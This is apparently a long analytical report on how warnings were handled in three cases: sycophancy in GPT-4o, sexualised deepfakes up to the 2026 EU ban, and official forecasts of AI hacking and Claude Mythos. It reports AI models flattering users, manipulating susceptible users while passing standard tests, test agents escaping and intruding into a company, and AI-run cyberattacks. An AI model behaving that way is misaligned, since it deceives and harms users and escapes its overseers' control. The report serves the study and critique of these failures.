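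Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in models ten times larger (*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, 2023). The models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept such sums when the user claimed to believe them. A few hours of extra training on examples where the user's opinion was irrelevant largely removed this tendency in all but the smallest model.

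The best-known study is Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four more realistic tasks:

- Asked to comment on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem, the assistants were kinder if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- Told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
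- A user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%.
- When a user named the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could identify the right one.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause by analyzing 15,000 human choices between pairs of replies. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with a proper explanation 45% of the time.

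Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to study training on the thumbs-up buttons of a consumer product, which none of the studies above had examined. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who rewarded it for that. When only 2% of users were open to such manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little.

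### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

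OpenAI thought memory might have made matters worse in some cases. Later evidence makes this plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. In an *A/B test*, in which a small group of real users tries the new version, people seemed to like it. The only bad sign came from OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly call it sycophantic.

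No check in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company was already aware of the risk. Its Model Spec, the published guide to how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Company researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

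OpenAI considered holding the update back because the testers were uneasy about it, but launched it because the trial users liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Staff changed its standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

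### Why the favourable number won

The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, though it looked like independent evidence. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then checked whether users approved. A sycophantic model should do well on such a test, so the good result gave OpenAI almost no information about whether the model had become sycophantic. The testers' impression was vague, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on what users liked.

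Besides launching or withholding the update, OpenAI could have spent a week finding out what the testers had noticed. Suppose a bad release would do 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week of testing would catch any serious fault. Under the cost-loss rule, the delay is worth it if the chance of such a fault is above 5%. Expert testers who felt uneasy are unlikely to have put the chance much lower than that.

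One thing would weaken this criticism. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every complaint about tone might never release anything. But it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so looking into each complaint would not have cost much. (How organisations come to discount warnings without numbers is a wider subject.)

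### Could anyone have known how large the effect would be?

A reasonable defence of OpenAI is that earlier research showed that sycophancy existed, but not that one update would increase it so sharply. When Sharma and colleagues had users hint at wrong answers, GPT-4 was the least easily swayed of the assistants. They also found that choosing replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that ChatGPT showed no significant sycophancy in their preliminary tests. Williams and colleagues got dramatic results, but from a small model and artificial users. Someone who had read all of this in March 2025 could not have said whether the new signal would increase sycophancy slightly or sharply.

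The formula in Shapira and colleagues' paper helps explain why. The size of the effect depends on how often the model already agrees, how much higher the reward model scores agreement, and how hard the developer trains the model. Outsiders knew none of these for GPT-4o, but OpenAI could measure them or, better, measure the effect directly in the finished model.

This defence fails because the research was specific enough to suggest a safeguard, which was to test for sycophancy before each release. Uncertainty about the size of the effect was a good reason to run such a test, which would have measured it. Sharma and colleagues had published their test questions and code 18 months earlier.

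Even a crude set of prompts about bad ideas and angry plans would probably have exposed the April update's sycophancy, since OpenAI could see it after two days of public use. The tests available in 2025 mostly checked whether models gave in on facts and opinions, while the worst of the sycophancy was emotional. Williams and colleagues had also shown that standard tests can miss harm aimed at a few people.

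OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was a response failure. The risk was specific and well documented, OpenAI's staff had discussed it, and the company had many months to build a test that should have taken days or weeks. It is unclear who took part in those discussions and whether they had any say over the release process. The decision to launch is easier to forgive, because the testers never named sycophancy as the problem. With a sycophancy test, OpenAI might not have needed to rely on the testers' instincts.

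### The new release rules and their results

On 2 May, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to make sycophancy tests part of the release process, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

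The first of these is close to an if-then commitment, but OpenAI did not say how bad a test score, or how many worried testers, would stop a release.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts meant to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the company was now measuring the problem and had reduced it, at least on its own test. The improvement may not be due to the new rules, since better training could have produced the same result.

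A stricter test of the rules is whether OpenAI would give up a launch over a model's behaviour. It did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which fits its promise of May 2025 well. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, which had given OpenAI a much stronger reason to be careful, and Astra had also done badly on the measurements. The 2025 rule was written for the harder case in which the measurements look good but testers are uneasy, and the Astra decision gives little evidence of what OpenAI would do then.

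### Reported harm and the lawsuits

Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people more dependent on them, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a particular death, and such claims are so far allegations.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's misuse of the platform. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four of them over suicides. A suit filed at the end of the year alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and himself.

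These cases should not be attributed to the April update, which was fully in use for only about three days. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from one of the groups representing the families, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o as a product. In the memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs list "heightened sycophancy" with memory and imitation of human empathy among the design features that they say made users dependent. If they are right, GPT-4o still had a less extreme form of the same fault after the rollback.

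The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure:

- On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI together and paused them until a single judge could take charge. Of the eight in the original request, five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).
- In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the murder-suicide case in favour of the state proceedings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) has the details).
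- The same month, another judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked. The woman who sued says that ChatGPT fed the man's delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
- In September a federal judge sent a suit by the state of Florida back to a state court, as Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports.

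None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT harmed anyone or whether OpenAI was at fault.

The number of lawsuits has kept growing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over what they call false claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and keep them engaged. That charge is more serious than OpenAI's account, in which the company says it made a mistake in combining reward signals and failed to test for the result.

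Plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025 claim that it released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, from the Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites the Associated Press. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so such warnings would predate the testers' unease about the update by about a year. If the plaintiffs can produce the warnings, with dates and the names of the executives who read them, then the response failure began with the original launch, and OpenAI could no longer say that nobody had identified the problem.

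## Sexualised deepfakes, from the first warnings to the bans of 2026

A *deepfake* is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did. Most deepfake videos that researchers have counted are pornography made without the consent of the women in them. Legislators had longer to act on sexualised deepfakes than OpenAI had to act on its escaped agents (weeks) or to build a test for sycophancy (many months). They had evidence of the problem from the end of 2017, but the US Congress did not make publishing such deepfakes a crime until 2025, and the European Union's ban on the tools that make them did not begin to apply until 2 December 2026.

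### The first videos and the first app

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos edited to show the faces of famous actresses. Samantha Cole reported on them for Motherboard that December. The user had built the software from free tools and public photographs, and Cole pointed out that the method would work on anybody with enough pictures online. Within about two months another user had released a program that let people make such videos with little technical skill.

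Nobody seems to have forecast this use of the technology, so the first videos probably reflect a failure of foresight. After that the harm was public. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, Pornhub and Twitter said they would remove such videos, and in September Google began letting victims ask it to remove the videos from search results. From July 2019 Virginia's law against sharing intimate images also covered fakes.

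In June 2019, Cole reported on DeepNude, an app that turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about half a minute. It worked only on women. The anonymous developer withdrew it within about a day, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. Buyers already had copies, though, and other people soon offered their own versions.

### What Deeptrace counted, and what later surveys found

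Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, published the first large count in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). It found 14,678 deepfake videos on public websites, up from 7,964 seven months earlier. Nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of them, and mainstream pornography sites held another 802. Together these made up 96% of the total, the source of the often-repeated claim that 96% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography. Everyone shown in the pornographic videos Deeptrace analysed was a woman, and almost all were entertainers.

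Deeptrace's 96% figure is probably roughly right, but it is not precise. Pornographic deepfakes were easy to find because a few sites collected them, while jokes and political clips were scattered across social media. Deeptrace also counted only videos, which left out DeepNude's still images, and it missed anything people sent privately.

A year later the same company, by then called Sensity, studied a bot on the messaging service Telegram that undressed women in photographs. Users had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women by the end of July 2020. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they mainly wanted to undress women they knew in real life. By October 2020 there was published evidence that the victims were no longer mainly celebrities.

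Surveys came later still. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries whether somebody had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, and 2.2% said yes. That figure could be too low, because victims often don't know that an image exists, but it could also be too high, because a few careless answers can inflate a number this small. In the same year the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, found that 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. Many students can know of the same case, so this does not mean that 15% were victims. In 2025 Thorn, a child-protection group, asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 whether they had been targets themselves, and about 6% said they had.

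The tools had meanwhile moved into ordinary app stores. Euronews (2026) puts downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million worldwide. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, gave the same total in January 2026 for apps it had found in Apple's and Google's stores. Some of these apps also do ordinary photo editing, so far fewer people must have used them to undress somebody. Six and a half years after DeepNude, Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps when journalists and the group's researchers pointed them out.

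### The American and British laws

On 13 June 2019, the law professor Danielle Citron told the House Intelligence Committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies had spread a fake sex video of her. California gave victims a right to sue that October, and other states followed, but almost six years passed before a federal law made publishing sexual deepfakes a crime.

A case at a Texas school led to the bill that finally passed. In October 2023 a boy used an app to make fake nudes of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and other girls. Some of the pictures stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

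From the day the Act was signed, anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-made, can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor. From 19 May 2026, platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rules. The Act does not ban making such images or selling tools that make them.

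Britain made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in January 2024. In June 2025 Parliament also passed a law against creating them. Ministers had the power to bring it into force but waited about seven months, until February 2026, after the Grok episode had embarrassed them.

| Warning or measurement | Early response | Later response | Lag to the later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First face-swap videos, December 2017 | Reddit closes the forum, February 2018 | Publishing becomes a US federal crime, May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
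| DeepNude, June 2019 | Developer withdraws the app within about a day | EU ban on such tools applies, December 2026 | 7 years 5 months |
| Deeptrace's count, September 2019 | California lets victims sue, October 2019 | US platforms must remove images within 48 hours, May 2026 | 6 years 8 months |
| Sensity's study of the Telegram bot, October 2020 | Italy's privacy regulator opens an inquiry | Creating a sexual deepfake becomes a crime in Britain, February 2026 | 5 years 4 months |

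### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, and makes the chatbot Grok. On 4 August 2025 it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity. A journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first attempt, without asking for nudity.

Ten days after the release, fifteen organisations sent a warning to the state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the FTC. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) noted that the spicy setting did not yet work on real photographs that users uploaded, but that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Although the forecast gave no date or probability, it was unusually specific in naming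 the company, the product, the decision to watch for and the result.

The torrent came 139 days later. In late December, X users found that they could reply to anyone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

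Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexualised:

- *The New York Times* ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised images of men, women or children. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images of that period, this gives about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

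The estimates differ largely because CCDH also counted men and children and used a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear. Neither method established whether the person in a picture was real or had agreed to it, so 3 million is not the number of victims. The most alarming figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without counting mistakes about age. Even the lowest of these numbers is enormous for eleven days on one website. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

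X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it stopped all users, paying or not, from using Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

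By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, according to Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*, and the company blocked such edits where they are illegal. European authorities opened cases under the EU's privacy law and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

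The groups behind the August letter wrote again on 5 January. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), they insist that this resulted from product choices made by people at xAI, not from "AI gone rogue". The record supports them, since xAI had a limit on real photographs in August but was offering a feature without one by the end of December. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but didn't mention the images.

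### How the ban got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, about a year and a half after Deeptrace's count. The Act took effect in stages from 2024. It dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for a woman whose classmates or colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her.

The EU ban was added to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 mostly to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. During the Grok episode, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called for a ban on nudification apps, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "looking into the matter" (BABL AI, *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*, 2026). MEPs put the ban into their amendments in March. Negotiators agreed on it on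 7 May, and in June the Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The package became law on 27 July, three days after publication, and the ban began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews that people saw a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to fill it. The ban would probably have taken much longer if a suitable bill had not already been on its way through Parliament.

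The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains who has to do what:

- A company may not offer a system intended to make such material.
- It also may not offer a general image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company has no adequate safeguards. Filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse can all count as safeguards.
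- A user may not use any AI system for this purpose, even a lawful one whose safeguards they have got round.

Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second rule fits Grok well, but the regulation's definition of the material leaves out partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. Most of the bikini pictures of January 2026 would therefore fall outside the ban, however humiliating they were. The Take It Down Act has much the same gap. The ban would have covered Grok's nudes and explicit images, and the safeguards against those might also have stopped some of the bikini pictures.

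### The first days of the EU ban

In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most sites relied on users to tick a box saying they had consent. In a test of ten sites with a photograph of a woman who does not exist, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

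This is good evidence that the sites make nudes easily, but weaker evidence that they break the law, because the ban protects identifiable people, not invented ones. Mantzarlis recognises this and suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Austria's Green party complained that the country had not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). The Commission used its existing powers under the DSA to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, but they are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began (European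 Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The first day of any law is weak evidence of how well it will work, but governments had known since July when the ban would start.

### Why it took so long

The victims' lack of political influence, which campaigners often blame for the delay, can't fully explain it. The victims were first actresses, then private women and schoolgirls, and few of them could get a company or a minister to answer. In Elliston Berry's case, Snapchat acted when a senator's office got in touch. But some victims are legislators themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for all 720 MEPs on 200 websites and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, had a manipulated image online at the time. Many of the others had a page in their name with a link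 to an undressing tool, or a leftover search result. Even with victims in the chamber, there was no ban until the Grok scandal. Legislators seem to have been moved more by a scandal that everyone could see at once than by the influence of the victims.

Free-speech objections were serious in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that a 48-hour removal deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking it, and that people would make false complaints to silence critics. These arguments shaped the laws and are one reason the EU regulation has a long passage on why its limits on expression are proportionate. They explain the timing less well, since only two members of the House voted against the Take It Down Act, and Europe, whose constitutional protection of speech is weaker, took longer to ban the tools than the United States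 took to punish publication.

Jurisdiction is a real problem, but mostly for enforcement. Shultz and colleagues note that much of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest companies. The disappearance of the Estonian site fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because it is only one site. Legislators could still have reached the companies that the offshore sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertised on Meta. Jurisdiction also doesn't explain the case of Grok, because its owner is a large American company that does business all over Europe.

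The last explanation is that legislators were focused on election deepfakes instead. This fits the early years, when Texas passed a law against election deepfakes (2019) before it had one on sexual deepfakes, and the first federal deepfake law, passed that December, required reports on foreign governments' use of deepfakes. It doesn't fit the later years well. By August 2025, 38 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to the Consumer Federation of America, while 28 had rules on election deepfakes, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. The focus on elections may have delayed legal protection for victims by a year or two, and the large number of election deepfakes predicted for 2024 mostly failed to appear.

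### Who failed, and at what

This case is unusual because legislators hardly needed a forecast after 2017. Deeptrace's count described harm that was already happening, so hindsight bias is mostly not a concern. When harm is ongoing, the relevant lead time runs until the next large wave, such as the school cases of 2023 or the deepfakes made with Grok.

Congress had the information by June 2019, from a witness at a committee hearing. The European Parliament had it by July 2021 at the latest, when a study it had commissioned, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, advised legislators to clarify which deepfake uses the AI Act should prohibit. Responding turned out to take little time. The Take It Down Act took eleven months from introduction to signature, and platforms had another year to prepare. The EU went from the MEPs' call to a working ban in under eleven months. South Korea had already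 made it a crime to create and spread sexual deepfakes in 2020. Congress and the EU therefore both had time to act before the school cases but did too little, which was a failure of response in both cases.

An earlier law might not have prevented much. Since 2022 anyone has been able to download image generators and run them privately, and South Korean schools had a deepfake scandal in 2024 despite the country's 2020 law. These are fair reasons not to expect a ban to end the abuse, but they do little to justify leaving the tools in the main app stores until 2026.

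xAI's case is easier to judge. The August warning went to regulators, and there is no public proof that anyone at xAI read it. But the company already restricted the spicy setting for real photographs, so its staff presumably understood the danger, and keeping a similar limit would have taken almost no time. Once the pressure was strong enough, X introduced one in about two weeks. xAI may have judged that the extra traffic was worth more than any penalty. The cost-loss rule would then give a different result for xAI than for the women in the pictures.

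The American regulators are harder to judge. They had a precise warning, four and a half months to act on it and, in most states, a law they could use. California's order in January shows that they could act quickly. But it is uncertain whether a letter from an attorney general in September would have changed xAI's plans, and the number of similar requests these offices receive is not public.

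## Official forecasts of AI hacking and the arrival of Claude Mythos

Official forecasts came before most of the harm from AI hacking, which was not the case with sexualised deepfakes. The British government published two such forecasts and attached probabilities to many of its judgements, so anyone can now score those judgements for accuracy.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published two forecasts. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared on 24 January 2024 and covers the following two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025.

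### How likely is "unlikely"?

British intelligence analysts express probabilities in a fixed set of terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists their approximate values:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
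| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The government prefers words to numbers because most of these judgements don't rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But people understand the words differently. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a quiz in which estimates varied more for "realistic possibility" than for any other phrase.

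Even an "unlikely" loss is well above the 10% at which the $20 million safeguard in the earlier example became worth buying.

### What the NCSC predicted

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks within two years. It expected AI to help mostly with things attackers already did, such as studying targets and writing convincing scam emails. Finding flaws in software and moving through a victim's network would still depend on human experts in the near term, and more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". In making these forecasts, the NCSC assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI, and it advised keeping that assumption under review.

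By May 2025, attackers were exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten this further. It considered it highly likely that skilled attackers would use AI to find more *zero-days*, flaws with no fix yet that the software's makers often don't know about. The NCSC was also almost certain that a "digital divide" would open between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not. But it thought "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and said that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

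The NCSC also warned that "Technical surprise is likely." That was correct, but nobody can choose a safeguard on the strength of it.

### From the espionage campaign to Mythos

In November 2025, six months after the second forecast, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets worldwide. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, describes both cases.

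On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Engineers with no security training had asked Mythos for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. *Claude Mythos #2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes these results at length.

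Anthropic's own results also advertise its product, so outside tests matter. The British government's AI Security Institute has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed a simulation involving industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version also passed that simulation in May, in three of ten attempts.

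The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against Mythos. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, with no human directing them.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Judgement | Probability given | What happened | Score |
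|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: attacks grow in number and impact within two years | Almost certain | Attackers exploited more flaws, but nobody has a good count of AI's share | Probably right |
| 2024: advanced uses arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | The first documented attack run largely by AI came to light in November 2025 | Right |
| 2024: finding flaws and moving through networks still depend on human experts | None | AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign | Wrong by late 2025 |
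| 2025: attackers exploit announced flaws sooner | Almost certain | The average fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026 | Right |
| 2025: AI helps skilled attackers find zero-days | Highly likely | Mythos could do this even for people without training | Right, but too narrow |
| 2025: a divide opens between defenders | Almost certain | About 50 organisations had Mythos at first, and most had nothing like it | Right |
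| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | In simulation in April 2026, against a real company in July 2026 | Right in kind, but mistimed |

IAPS's 20-hour average probably exaggerates the change, because it can't yet include any flaws announced in 2026 that attackers will need a year to exploit.

The last score is debatable, because people did some of the work in the 2025 campaign and no attacker had directed OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. But an intrusion into a working company with no skilled human in the loop is close to what the NCSC described, and it came 14 months after the forecast. This doesn't prove that the probability was wrong, since about three in ten events given a 30% chance should happen. The NCSC's statement that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop" is harder to defend, because it had no probability attached.

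The error probably happened because progress sped up. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Suppose that in May 2025 models were three doublings away from running an attack alone. They would get there in May 2027 if each doubling took eight months, but in July 2026 if each took 4.7 months.

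Officials corrected the date in June 2026, when the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "The timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, when Mythos had already existed for months.

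### What a timing error does to preparation

How much harm a wrong date does depends on how long the safeguard takes. Call the response time R. Let m be the margin, meaning how long before the forecast date an organisation plans to be ready, and let e be how early the event arrives. If e is no larger than m, the safeguard is already in place and the error is harmless. Otherwise, an organisation that starts work no later than the day of the event is unprotected for this long:

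exposure = the smaller of R and (e − m)

A water company that expects automated attacks in January 2028, needs 12 months to prepare and allows no margin would start in January 2027. If the attacks come in July 2027, the work is half done and the company is exposed for six months. If they come in July 2026, it hasn't started and is exposed for the full 12 months. A six-month margin would prevent the first exposure but not shorten the second.

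A forecast date is therefore *badly* wrong when the error is larger than the margin. A three-month error may hardly matter to a software company that can fix a flaw in a week, but a power plant that installs fixes once a quarter could miss its only chance to prepare.

The water company's main mistake was to treat a probability as a date. "Unlikely to 2027" meant a 25–35% chance of attacks by then, so if the company's cost-loss threshold was 10%, it should have started work in May 2025. The NCSC's timing error would have done little harm to an organisation that did so.

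### Had US officials been told?

thezvi asserts that US officials "absolutely were warned" about Mythos but that many were surprised because senior people had kept insisting such a thing would never happen. The first half is well documented. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, puts Anthropic's warnings to US officials at least a month before 10 April, and Axios described them in print on 29 March. They were specific, since Anthropic named the model and said that it made large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

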